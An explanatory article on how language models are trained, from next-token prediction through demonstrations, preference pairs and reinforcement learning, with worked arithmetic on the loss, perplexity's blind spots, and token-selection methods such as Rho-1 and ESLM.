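# Next-word prediction and direct feedback as ways of teaching a language model what is wanted

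## The four training signals and what each one tells the model

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. It can write whole answers by picking a word, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers train it mostly by having it predict existing documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and computer code. People want answers they can use, so in later, much shorter stages developers train the model on more direct evidence of what people want: examples of good answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and scores for answers the model has written itself.

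There are four training signals, counting the documents. They differ in how much information they contain about what people want, and enormously in how much of each is available.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model predicts tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the probabilities sum to one. After "Do not drink alcohol while taking this", a model might assign 0.5 to "medicine" and 0.3 to "medication", and divide the remaining 0.2 among thousands of other tokens.

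Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is the surprisal: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A token to which the model gave probability one half costs 1 bit, a token at 1 in 100 costs 6.6 bits, and a token at 99 in 100 costs a little over 0.01 bits. The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average over all the tokens:

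$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. N is the number of tokens, and xₜ is the token at position t.

In one training step, a program computes the loss on a batch of text and works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would lower that loss. It then moves every parameter a small distance in that direction. This procedure, called gradient descent, is the same whether the correct answers come from a human annotator or from somewhere else. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism*, a philosophy paper on what machine learning suggests about human learning, that for next-token prediction the answers come from the text. Each token is the correct answer for the position before it, so a passage of 1,001 tokens supplies 1,000 exercises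 with solutions, and nobody has to label anything.

At each of those positions, the model receives the true earlier tokens, even where it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. It makes training fast because the whole passage is known in advance, so the program can score all positions in a single pass. However, the model never has to continue from its own mistakes during this kind of training. In use it does, because each token it generates becomes part of the text it must continue.

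### One question under each signal

Suppose someone asks, "Can I take this medicine with alcohol?" A good reply would probably ask which medicine, say what is known about it, and suggest asking a pharmacist if the answer is still unclear. This question could come up in training with each of the four signals.

**A web page.** A forum page contains the question, and the next post reads "I had three beers on it and felt fine." Training raises the probability of those words in that place. The signal shows only that this text followed that text, not whether the poster was right or whether the person who asked got what they needed. The model has to infer such things from patterns across many pages, such as the different ways hospital leaflets and forum threads continue.

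A model with only this training, called a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer it. In *Lecture 1* of a course on the later training stages, Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and an Arizona senator, as a list in a document might. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size that had also gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Lambert adds that recent base models are more flexible because developers now mix other kinds of data into their training.

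In a **demonstration**, someone writes a question and a good answer, and the model trains on the pair. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a controlled study that takes a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, through its successive training stages. It lists cross-entropy as the objective for both documents and demonstrations, except that for demonstrations only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, not the question.

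The choice of text has changed. Somebody selected this answer as the kind of thing the model should write, so the signal carries information about what is wanted. It doesn't show which features of the answer mattered. The warning about drowsiness may have been essential and the opening phrase accidental, but the loss averages over both in the same way. A demonstration also contains no bad answer, so the model gets no direct evidence of where the boundary between good and bad answers is.

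**A pair of answers.** One reply asks which medicine the person is taking, and the other says that a drink or two is usually harmless. An annotator or another model marks the first as better. Developers can train on such pairs directly or use them to train a reward model, a separate model that learns to score answers.

A preference mark records only which of two answers was preferred. Both answers may be poor, and the mark doesn't give the reason for the choice. If the preferred answer is both more cautious and longer, either quality could equally explain the preference. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found this problem in their own data, as they describe in *Olmo 3*, the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In a fifth of the pairs from one source, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat questions,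 they kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens.

The comparison can nevertheless hold information that the better answer alone does not. The same team took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on demonstrations and averaged 70.3 over ten benchmark tests. When they trained it further on answers from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, as demonstrations, the average fell to 64.5. When they instead paired the same kind of answers with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B and trained the model to prefer the better of each pair, the average rose to 72.9. The team guesses that the larger model's answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already seen, so it could not improve by imitating them but could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers. This result comes from one development model, and the model's score on a test of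 following precise instructions fell under both treatments.

**A score.** In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answer to the question, and a reward model or an automatic check returns a number. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, derives the rule for doing so, and a short version fits here. Write J for the average reward over all the answers y that the model might give to a prompt x:

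$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the parameters. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is itself an average over answers that the model samples:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

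In the policy gradient method, the model writes an answer, and the training algorithm finds the direction of parameter change that would make the answer's tokens more probable and multiplies it by the reward. A positive reward makes the answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. The calculation doesn't need the gradient of the reward, so almost anything that returns a number can provide the reward.

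If the reward is 1 and the text comes from a document rather than the model, the expression inside the brackets becomes the ordinary next-token update, up to a constant. Reinforcement learning therefore differs from prediction in two ways. It trains on text the model wrote itself (the training is on-policy), and it gives that text a weight that can be negative.

In practice developers subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average over several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes four answers about the medicine, which score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the weights become +0.4, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.4. In the simpler algorithms every token of an answer gets the same weight, so the decisive question "Which medicine is it?" and the word "the" in the same reply both receive +0.4. Training needs many answers to separate the tokens that raised the score from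 those that happened to be in the same answers. Rothschild describes the same difficulty in chess, where the player learns after a long game that it won or lost, but not which moves were responsible. If all four answers get the same score, the weights are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups.

### The order of the stages in Olmo 3

Most developers who publish a model release only the finished product. The Olmo 3 team also released the data and the intermediate versions, so the whole sequence is open to inspection. These are the stages for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, the smaller of the two versions meant for ordinary conversation, as Ettinger and colleagues report them:

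| Stage | Signal | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Next-token prediction on general text, 76% of it web pages | 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | Next-token prediction on selected text, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers | 100 billion tokens |
| Long-context extension | Next-token prediction, with many long documents | 50 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | 2.15 million prompts |
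| Preference tuning | Pairs of answers | 260,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for the model's own answers | 172,000 prompts |

In practice, the training signals are less separate than the table shows. The demonstration stage started from a related model that had already trained on some 2.3 million other demonstrations, most of them with written-out reasoning. Demonstrations also appear well before that stage. About 6% of the midtraining text consists of instructions with answers, and roughly another 8% consists of worked reasoning. The developers removed the special markers that separate the speakers in a chat and joined the messages with blank lines, so that a conversation looks like any other document. In a trial run, a midtraining mix with this material beat one without it on every group of tests for the base model, averaging 50.7 against 48.8. Ordinary next-token prediction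 can therefore teach a model what is wanted if someone includes examples of it in the documents.

The direct feedback often conveys what people want only indirectly. Many of the preferred answers were labeled that way because a large model wrote them and a small one wrote the alternative; for others, a GPT model did the judging. In reinforcement learning, a program can check a mathematical result or run code against tests, but it can't check an answer to the medicine question. About 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts are general chat like this. For open-ended questions, another language model, Qwen3 32B, which itself learned largely from documents, scores the answer between 0 and 1. Lambert remarks that much of what is called human feedback now comes from AI systems.

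*LIMA*, a 2023 paper quoted by Lambert, proposes that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining and afterwards only learns which format to use with its users. The scores of the larger Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B fit poorly with the strong form of that view. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the model scored 8.2 after demonstrations, 23.3 after preference pairs and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, it scored 42.2, 69.7 and 59.8 after the same stages, so reinforcement learning reversed some of the gain from preference pairs. The improvement on AIME is more than a change of format, but much of the ability may already have been latent in the base model, which had read a good deal of worked mathematics by then. Benchmark scores alone cannot settle whether it was.

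Training the base model took more than 90% of the computing for Olmo 3, all of it spent on predicting the next token. Developers use that target because text supplies trillions of correct answers for free, not because it expresses what a person asking about medicine and alcohol would want to hear.

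## What the loss gains from a word that is easy to guess

Many of the words in a text are very easy to predict. After "ask your doctor or", a good model gives "pharmacist" nearly all of the probability. Training on a word the model already expects does almost nothing to improve its prediction of that word, as a little arithmetic shows.

### The push on the correct word

Before it has probabilities, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With zᵢ for the score of token i:

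$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose that token c is the one that actually came next. Its surprisal, in natural logarithms, is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator minus the token's own score. Gradient descent moves each score in the direction that lowers this quantity, and the derivatives give the strength of the push:

$$\text{push on } z_c = 1-p_c,\qquad \text{push on } z_j=-p_j\ \text{ for every other token } j$$

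The loss pushes the correct token's score up with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. It pushes every other token's score down with a strength equal to that token's probability, so the pushes sum to zero.

| Probability of the correct word | Surprisal in bits | Push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.9 |
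| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

So "pharmacist" at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and a word at 0.1 gets one 90 times as strong. (This compares the pushes at the output. How far the parameters move also depends on the rest of the network.)

Small pushes could add up over millions of leaflets, but leaflets in which a different word follows the phrase push the other way. Suppose "pharmacist" follows the phrase in 99 leaflets out of 100, "nurse" follows it in one, and the model gives "pharmacist" a probability of 0.99. The 99 leaflets each push the score for "pharmacist" up by 0.01, for a total of 0.99, and the one with "nurse" pushes it down by 0.99. The net push is zero, so the model has nothing more to learn from the phrase. Statisticians call a model calibrated when its probabilities match the frequencies in this way. In general, if a token follows a context with frequency q and the model gives it probability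 p, the average push on its score is q − p.

An easy word can therefore still be worth training on if the model is not yet confident enough. With "pharmacist" at 0.90 instead of 0.99, the same hundred leaflets give a total upward push of 9.9 and a downward push of 0.9. If "nurse" holds the remaining probability, correcting both probabilities lowers the average loss from 0.18 to 0.08 bits per occurrence of the phrase. In real text few contexts repeat exactly, so the pushes balance only roughly, across many contexts that the model treats alike.

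### Learned words, learnable words and words no model could guess

The average surprisal at a position splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}=\underbrace{\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{1}{q_i}}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\text{excess}}$$

The floor is the entropy of the next word, and it remains even for a perfect model. Training can remove only the excess.

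A word that the model has already learned to predict, like "pharmacist", has a low floor (the surprisal that no model could remove) and little excess above it. A word that the model could still learn to predict has a large excess, such as the answer to a multiplication for a model that hasn't yet picked up multiplication. A word that no model could guess, such as the batch number on a box of tablets, has a high floor. It produces high surprisal and a strong push each time, but the pushes favour a different number on every box and largely cancel, unless the same text comes up often enough for the model to memorise it. We can't tell from a surprisal of 3.32 bits on a single token whether the word was learnable or noise.

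The boundary between learnable words and noise also depends on the model. A name that nobody could guess at its first appearance is easy to guess at its second if the model can look back far enough. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) treat the floor on the loss as falling when the model takes more preceding words into account. They argue that a model needs enough training text to detect the faint statistical links between distant words, so its usable reach grows with the data. Based on their measurements of simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles, ten times as much text should extend the reach by a factor of three to four. They use such measurements to predict how fast the loss falls with more data, and small models trained from scratch follow the prediction closely. It is not yet known whether the prediction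 holds at the scale of commercial models. The floor also depends on what the network's architecture allows it to compute, according to a theorem in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026).

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about 10 million tokens for the Pythia models, a family of open models in graded sizes. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but these tokens contributed very little to the mean loss. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which the model had given probabilities between about 1 in 30 and 1 in 1,000. Any one of those tokens may have been either learnable or noise.

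### Later words train the positions of easy ones

An easy word is both something to predict and a place where the model computes. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each position, a transformer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which later positions can use through a mechanism called attention. At the word "pharmacist", the model can therefore compute information about the leaflet that it won't need until twenty words later.

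Training encourages this because the loss at a later word also depends on what the network did earlier. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient as a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position i (their values are the same at every position), and ℓⱼ is the loss at position j. The terms with j = i improve the prediction of the next word. The others adjust the computation at one position to improve the prediction at a later one. A passage of 1,000 positions has 1,000 terms of the first kind and 499,500 of the second, though many of them will be tiny.

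To find out how much the second sort matters, Wu and colleagues removed it, using what they call myopic training. Later positions can still read the earlier hidden states, but the losses at later positions no longer adjust those states. The first test was an artificial task in which each position receives a random number x. The correct output is sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions and otherwise the current number. A small network does well if it computes and stores one sine at each position, even though that sine doesn't help with the current output, but it does badly if it has to compute all ten at once. When 30% of the outputs required the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, against 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Even when only 1% of outputs required it, the errors were 0.096 and 1.10.

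The effect was much smaller on ordinary English. A model of the GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. With no access to earlier positions, the loss was 5.33. Most of what later words take from earlier positions is therefore information that was already useful where the network computed it. The paper calls such information breadcrumbs. However, the gap in loss between myopic and normal training grew with model size in tests on Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters. These experiments all used passages of 64 tokens, which leave little room for looking far ahead, so they may well understate the effect in long documents.

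Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another route in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't help. One of their toy tasks shows why losses from later positions matter. The first half of each sequence is random, so the model can't learn to predict it. Predicting the second half requires identifying which token most often followed the letter A in the first half. Two-layer models with normal training learned to mark, throughout the random half, whether the preceding token was an A. With myopic training, they could not learn the task.

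Rofin and colleagues then studied a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so a perfect next-move predictor can ignore them. The model still represented those squares, though less well than the others. When the researchers traced this representation back through training, they found that the losses on later moves contributed to it and the shared parameters contributed more, while the estimated contribution of the loss on the next move was compatible with zero.

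How far ahead the hidden states carry information seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when models were trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, their hidden states carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On a task that rewards working backwards from the goal, the hidden states carried a good deal of information about distant tokens.

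There is also some evidence that a model doesn't need the positions of easy words for computation. *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking* (2025) relies on an earlier finding that deleting low-surprisal tokens from a prompt does relatively little harm to a model's understanding of it. Deleting them ought to do more harm if their positions were indispensable. Other positions can probably do most of the computation in a trained model, but that doesn't mean the model makes no use of easy words during training.

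How easy a word is to guess also depends on the reader. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, has used the example of a detective story in which the detective is about to name the culprit at the end. If there are eight suspects, a reader who has no idea who did it has a loss of 3 bits on the name, while a reader who has solved the case and is 99% sure has a loss of 0.0145 bits. To lower its loss on the name without having memorized the answer, a model must connect clues from hundreds of pages earlier. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever makes the general claim that a network which predicts text very well learns some representation of the process that produced the text.

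The example shows how much a model may have to work out to predict a single word, but not that models do work it out, since a model that has read a review that gives away the ending lowers its loss by the same 3 bits. In a novel of 100,000 words, 3 bits lower the average loss by 0.00003 bits per word.

### A synonym and a safety warning cost the same

A more serious problem than wasted effort on easy words is that the loss depends only on how probable the model made a word, not on how much the choice of word matters. If a writer could equally well have put "big" or "large", and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is one bit. The loss is also one bit if the model is equally undecided between "safe" and "unsafe" in "with alcohol, this medicine is …", and the push is 0.5 in both cases.

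The two cases differ over many documents. A writer's choice of synonym is mostly chance, so the pushes cancel. Safety depends on the medicine, so the pushes for any given medicine mostly agree and the model can learn from them. Training favours the safety question here because its answer is predictable. It would favour the synonyms just as strongly if a publisher's house style made them equally predictable.

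Now suppose that one word in 1,000 decides whether a piece of advice is right, and that training raises the probability of the correct word there from 0.5 to 0.99. The surprisal of that word falls from 1 bit to 0.0145. Averaged over all the words, the improvement is

$$\frac{1-0.0145}{1000}\approx 0.001\ \text{bits per word}$$

One change to the model turns advice that is right half the time into advice that is nearly always right. The model could lower the loss by the same amount by making every word in the text 0.07% more probable, for example by raising a probability of 0.5 to 0.5003, which nobody would notice.

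Training pushes the model toward the decisive word as strongly as toward any other word with probability 0.5. But the improvement competes with thousands of others for the model's limited capacity and training time, and it counts for no more than any other saving of 0.001 bits.

The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues is a theory of how this competition goes. It supposes that prediction depends on a large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Continuing a numbered sequence would be one, and recalling a particular fact another. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't. Quantum number k is useful on a fraction pₖ of all tokens and lowers the loss on those from b to a, so learning it lowers the mean loss by (b − a)pₖ. The best order in which to learn quanta is then simply by how often they are useful. If their frequencies follow a power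 law, the mean loss after the first n quanta does as well:

$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad L_n-a\ \propto\ n^{-\alpha}$$

This matches the smooth decline in loss that developers see as models grow. For the Pythia models, α was about 0.083, so the first quantum would be useful about 1,800 times as often as the thousandth. The formula doesn't include how much a skill matters to people. A model would therefore be late to learn a skill that people need only in emergencies and that rarely helps to predict a web page.

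Michaud and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, some much more frequent than others. Their networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss declined smoothly. The evidence from real language is weaker. They grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that these tokens draw on the same skill, and found that group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicts −1.08, and they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Predictions for most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one, so most tokens would have to depend on many quanta at once. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

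Other researchers still use the discrete-skills model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a formula for training on limited text, in which model size and the amount of unique text together determine how many skills a language model can learn. Cagnetta and colleagues explain declining loss without discrete skills, attributing it to the language model's use of text from further and further back. The point about importance holds under either explanation, because it depends only on the loss being an average that weights every word equally.

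### Decisive words that the average hides

If the average gives decisive words so little weight, two models with similar losses could differ widely in what they can do. Researchers have shown this most clearly for reading long documents. They often report perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so a loss of 3 bits is a perplexity of 8. Developers had cited low perplexity as proof that their models could handle very long texts, but some of those models then did badly on tests of that ability.

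Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, looked at LongEval, a test in which a model reads a document of many labelled lines and must report the number in one of them. The answer begins by repeating the question ("the … in line … is") and ends with the number. The question alone is enough to predict the opening words. Whether models passed the test was closely related to their perplexity on the number but had almost no relation to their perplexity on the opening words.

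Ordinary text doesn't come with its decisive words marked, so they devised a way to find them. A strong model predicts each token twice, once with the whole preceding document and once with only the last few thousand tokens. If the full document makes the token much more probable, the token depends on something far back. In a collection of US government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens became more than about seven times as probable with the full document. The authors also dropped tokens that stayed improbable even then, and computed perplexity on the remainder only. They call this measure LongPPL. Here is how the two measures correlated with the scores of various models on three tests of long-document ability (since low perplexity is good, a useful measure should come close to −1):

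| Test | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.97 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.85 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.83 |

Ordinary perplexity was useless, and on two of the tests it was slightly misleading. The same formula worked well when it covered only the right tokens, which suggests that the problem was the averaging, not the logarithm. Much depends on leaving out the other tokens, though. A version that kept all the tokens and gave the important ones more weight reached only −0.43, −0.21 and −0.17.

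Distant text helps predict more than one word in ten. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) counted every token that became more probable when the available text doubled, however small the change, and found that they made up more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. Many of these gains are slight, but a few are very large. The choice of decisive tokens also doesn't carry over from one purpose to another. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tried LongPPL on short reasoning texts, where it correlated at about 0.6 with the quantity of interest, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

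*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have a very low average loss on a string of zeros and ones and still copy it wrongly. For a broad class of transformers, if the model copies some endlessly growing string with complete confidence, there must be other long strings that it copies wrongly while its average loss on them approaches zero. The typical case is a long row of zeros with a single 1 at the end, which the model copies as another 0. If the model gives the final 1 a probability of 0.01 and gets 999 zeros right with near certainty, its average loss is below 0.007 bits per symbol, even though the copy is wrong. As the string grows, the gradient of the average loss also shrinks towards zero, so training hardly corrects the error. Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google, showed the same pattern when asked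 to copy such strings, though with a good deal of noise.

The loss also depends on both how often a model is right and how confident it is, a second weakness that is unrelated to length. On a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 90% of the time but always 99% sure of its answer has an average loss of 0.68 bits. A model that is right 85% of the time and always 85% sure has an average loss of 0.61 bits, so choosing the model with the lower loss means choosing the one that makes more mistakes.

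In practice, the loss is a fairly good guide for broad comparisons. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), models that reach the same loss on the same training data also have similar losses on many other tasks, even when one is a transformer and the other has the quite different Mamba architecture. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), all seven models trained on altered versions of the text had higher average accuracy over five tests than the one trained on plain text. Ranking the models by loss gave a slightly different order from ranking them by accuracy, but at 150 million parameters the individual test scores were too noisy for a fine ranking.

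*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found clearer exceptions. It compared models of the same size and training length that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters a little at every step. Models with lower loss usually did better on later tasks. But some models with nearly equal losses performed differently, and in three of the five groups, some models did worse than others with higher loss. Choosing the weight decay by loss alone would not always have produced the best final model.

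## Training on some words and not others

The loss weights every word equally, so some researchers have tried excluding some words from it. The model still reads the whole document, but only its predictions at chosen positions count towards the loss. These positions are hard to choose. High surprisal is a poor guide, because it ranks a batch number above the answer to a multiplication that the model could learn.

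### Excess loss and Rho-1

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, used a second model to tell such words apart. They first trained this reference model on a small collection of the kind of text they wanted. For mathematics it held half a billion tokens, some written by GPT models and some selected by hand. The reference model then assigned a loss to every token in a much larger collection of web pages. Finally they trained the main model on the web pages, computing the excess loss of each token, which is the main model's current loss minus the reference model's:

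$$\text{excess}(x_t)=\log\frac{1}{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}-\log\frac{1}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

At each step the training program ranks the tokens in a batch by excess loss, keeps the top 60% or 70%, and averages the ordinary loss over those alone. Here are three invented cases, with losses in natural logarithms:

| Word | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pharmacist" after "ask your doctor or" | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
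| The answer to a multiplication | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| A batch number | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Ranking by current loss would put the batch number first, but ranking by excess loss puts the multiplication first by a wide margin, because the reference model has learned to predict it. The reference loss substitutes for the lowest achievable loss, which nobody can observe directly.

Lin and colleagues had reason to think that many tokens could be left out of training. They continued the training of TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages from the OpenWebMath collection. As it trained, they tracked the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens, fitted a straight line to each token's losses, and ignored changes smaller than 0.2. The loss stayed low on 51% of the tokens, stayed high on 11%, rose on 12% and fell on 26%. Only the last group showed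 clear progress, so a quota of 60% is generous.

They then compared ordinary training with selective training on the same web pages, keeping 60% of the tokens for TinyLlama and 70% for the larger Mistral 7B. GSM8K consists of school word problems and MATH of competition problems:

| Test | TinyLlama 1.1B, all tokens | Selected tokens | Mistral 7B, all tokens | Selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
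| GSM8K | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| Average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

These are very large gains for a method that adds no documents to the main model's training and removes a third of its targets.

### The curated text brings in a preference

Excess loss depends on more than whether a word is learnable. The standard phrases of a web forum, such as the line that counts a member's posts, are easy to learn, but a reference model trained on worked mathematics predicts them badly. If the current model has a loss of 1.5 on such a phrase and the reference model has a loss of 3.0, the excess is −1.5 and the current model does not train on the phrase. It trains on a word only if it predicts that word poorly and the curated text makes the word more predictable.

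Whoever picks the curated text is therefore expressing a preference, even though the model is still trained only to predict the next word. If the reference model were trained on pharmacists' answers, selection would tend to keep the words of a page where someone asks which medicine the person is taking, and to drop "I had three beers on it and felt fine."

Lin and colleagues also trained a reference model on OpenWebMath itself, so that it would not favour better text, and kept the tokens that it predicted fairly well and with fair certainty. The average score on six mathematics tests rose from 21.5 to 24.8. With the curated reference model, the average on the same tests was 44.1. The two versions ranked tokens by different formulas, so the comparison isn't clean, but most of the improvement seems to come from the curated text and only a little from removing noise.

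The curated text also resembled the tests. Part of it came from MetaMath, a set of problems and solutions that other researchers made by having a GPT model rework the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. The main model did not train on those problems in this stage, but they influenced which words of the web pages it trained on.

The advantage shrank after both versions were trained further on 69,000 worked solutions that use a calculator-like programming tool. On tests with that tool, the selectively trained 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 56.9, compared with 50.7 for the other version, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 75.3, compared with 72.6. The tests differ from the earlier ones, but we would expect this pattern if the selectively trained models had already learned some of what models learn from the worked solutions.

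For general text, the team trained the reference model on 1.9 billion tokens from sources such as Tulu 2 and OpenHermes 2.5, which are collections of instructions with good answers. Selective training on 80 billion tokens then raised scores by an average of 6.8% over 15 tests. The team also suggests, but did not try, training a reference model on text that is helpful, truthful and harmless, which might give a base model some of the wanted behaviour before any direct feedback.

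The reference model probably has to be good as well as suitable. Using a 1.1-billion-parameter reference model to choose the words for Llama 2 7B raised the average score only from 43.5 to 44.4.

### Selection without a reference model

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *ESLM*, use the model being trained, rather than a reference model, to select passages and tokens. The method first runs the text through only the first few layers of the network, which takes little compute, and discards the passages with the lowest average loss. It then runs the remaining passages through the full network and excludes the tokens with the lowest loss from the training target. A second version replaces loss with entropy, the uncertainty in the model's prediction before it is compared with the correct token.

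The method drops only the lowest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of words at each step, far fewer than Rho-1. It must be more cautious because the current model's loss cannot separate words the model could learn to predict from words that are impossible to guess. Of the three words in the table above, the loss version would drop "pharmacist" and keep the batch number.

Bal and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on general text. At 350 million parameters, ESLM needed up to 22.5% less computation than ordinary training to reach a given validation loss. But it took longer, because current chips work best on regular blocks of numbers and selection leaves gaps in them. At 124 million parameters, ordinary training reached the target loss in 5.3 hours, while the two versions of ESLM took 9.9 and 11.7 hours.

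The ESLM experiments also included Rho-1. With 124 million parameters and equal computation, the averages over nine general tests were 39.4 and 39.0 for the two versions of ESLM, 38.5 for ordinary training and 38.5 for Rho-1. Rho-1 did not reproduce the large gains of its original experiments, but the conditions were very different. Lin and colleagues had continued the training of existing models toward mathematics and tested them on mathematics. ESLM's own lead is less than one point, which is smaller than the standard error on several of the individual tests. The table also gives each model's best score at any time during training, which favours lucky fluctuations.

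None of these studies tested selection at the scale of a commercial model. Lin and colleagues used models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 80 billion tokens of training text, and they think very large models may learn to focus on useful words without help. Bal and colleagues used even smaller models.

Other researchers have applied the idea to supervised fine-tuning, where somebody has already chosen the text. *ssToken* (2025) describes a version that trains the reference model on good examples of the task, and calls for more practical methods that avoid this step. Leaving words out may help less in fine-tuning. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on demonstrations with different shares of the tokens left out. Leaving out a fifth made little difference to the model's scores on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, but leaving out two fifths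 lowered them considerably. The share of first attempts that solved a problem was 46.3% with all tokens, 45.7% with a fifth left out and 35.0% with two fifths left out. On the 2025 edition of the competition, the figures were 32.1%, 33.4% and 24.0%.

### Words outside the loss still serve as context

If a word is left out of the loss, the model isn't trained to predict it, but every later prediction still depends on it. This is convenient for easy words, because the model can still compute at their positions, but a problem for wrong or misleading ones.

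Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, measured tokens' roles as context and as prediction targets separately. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in the training text and compared several ways of training on it. In one, the model had to predict the wrong tokens but saw only the correct ones as context. In another, it saw the wrong tokens as context but had to predict the correct ones. The wrong tokens were either random, with an average loss of 17.4 under a cleanly trained model, or plausible ones suggested by a small language model, with an average loss of 6.6. The original tokens had an average loss of 4.0.

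The random tokens did more damage to the model's predictions on clean text when used as targets, while the plausible tokens did more when used as context. This reversal also appeared in two other model families and in every repeated run. A fluent mistake is easy to predict from the words before it, so its own loss does little to reveal it, but it is misleading about the words that follow.

The team then gave the training program a list of exactly which tokens were wrong, which no real project has. Leaving the plausible wrong tokens out of the loss repaired none of the damage. Compared with training on every token, it made a GPT-2 model slightly worse and made no difference to a SmolLM2 model. Keeping every token in the loss and adding a marker to the wrong ones, which the model could see when making all later predictions, repaired 39% of the damage in the GPT-2 model and 41% in the SmolLM2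 model.

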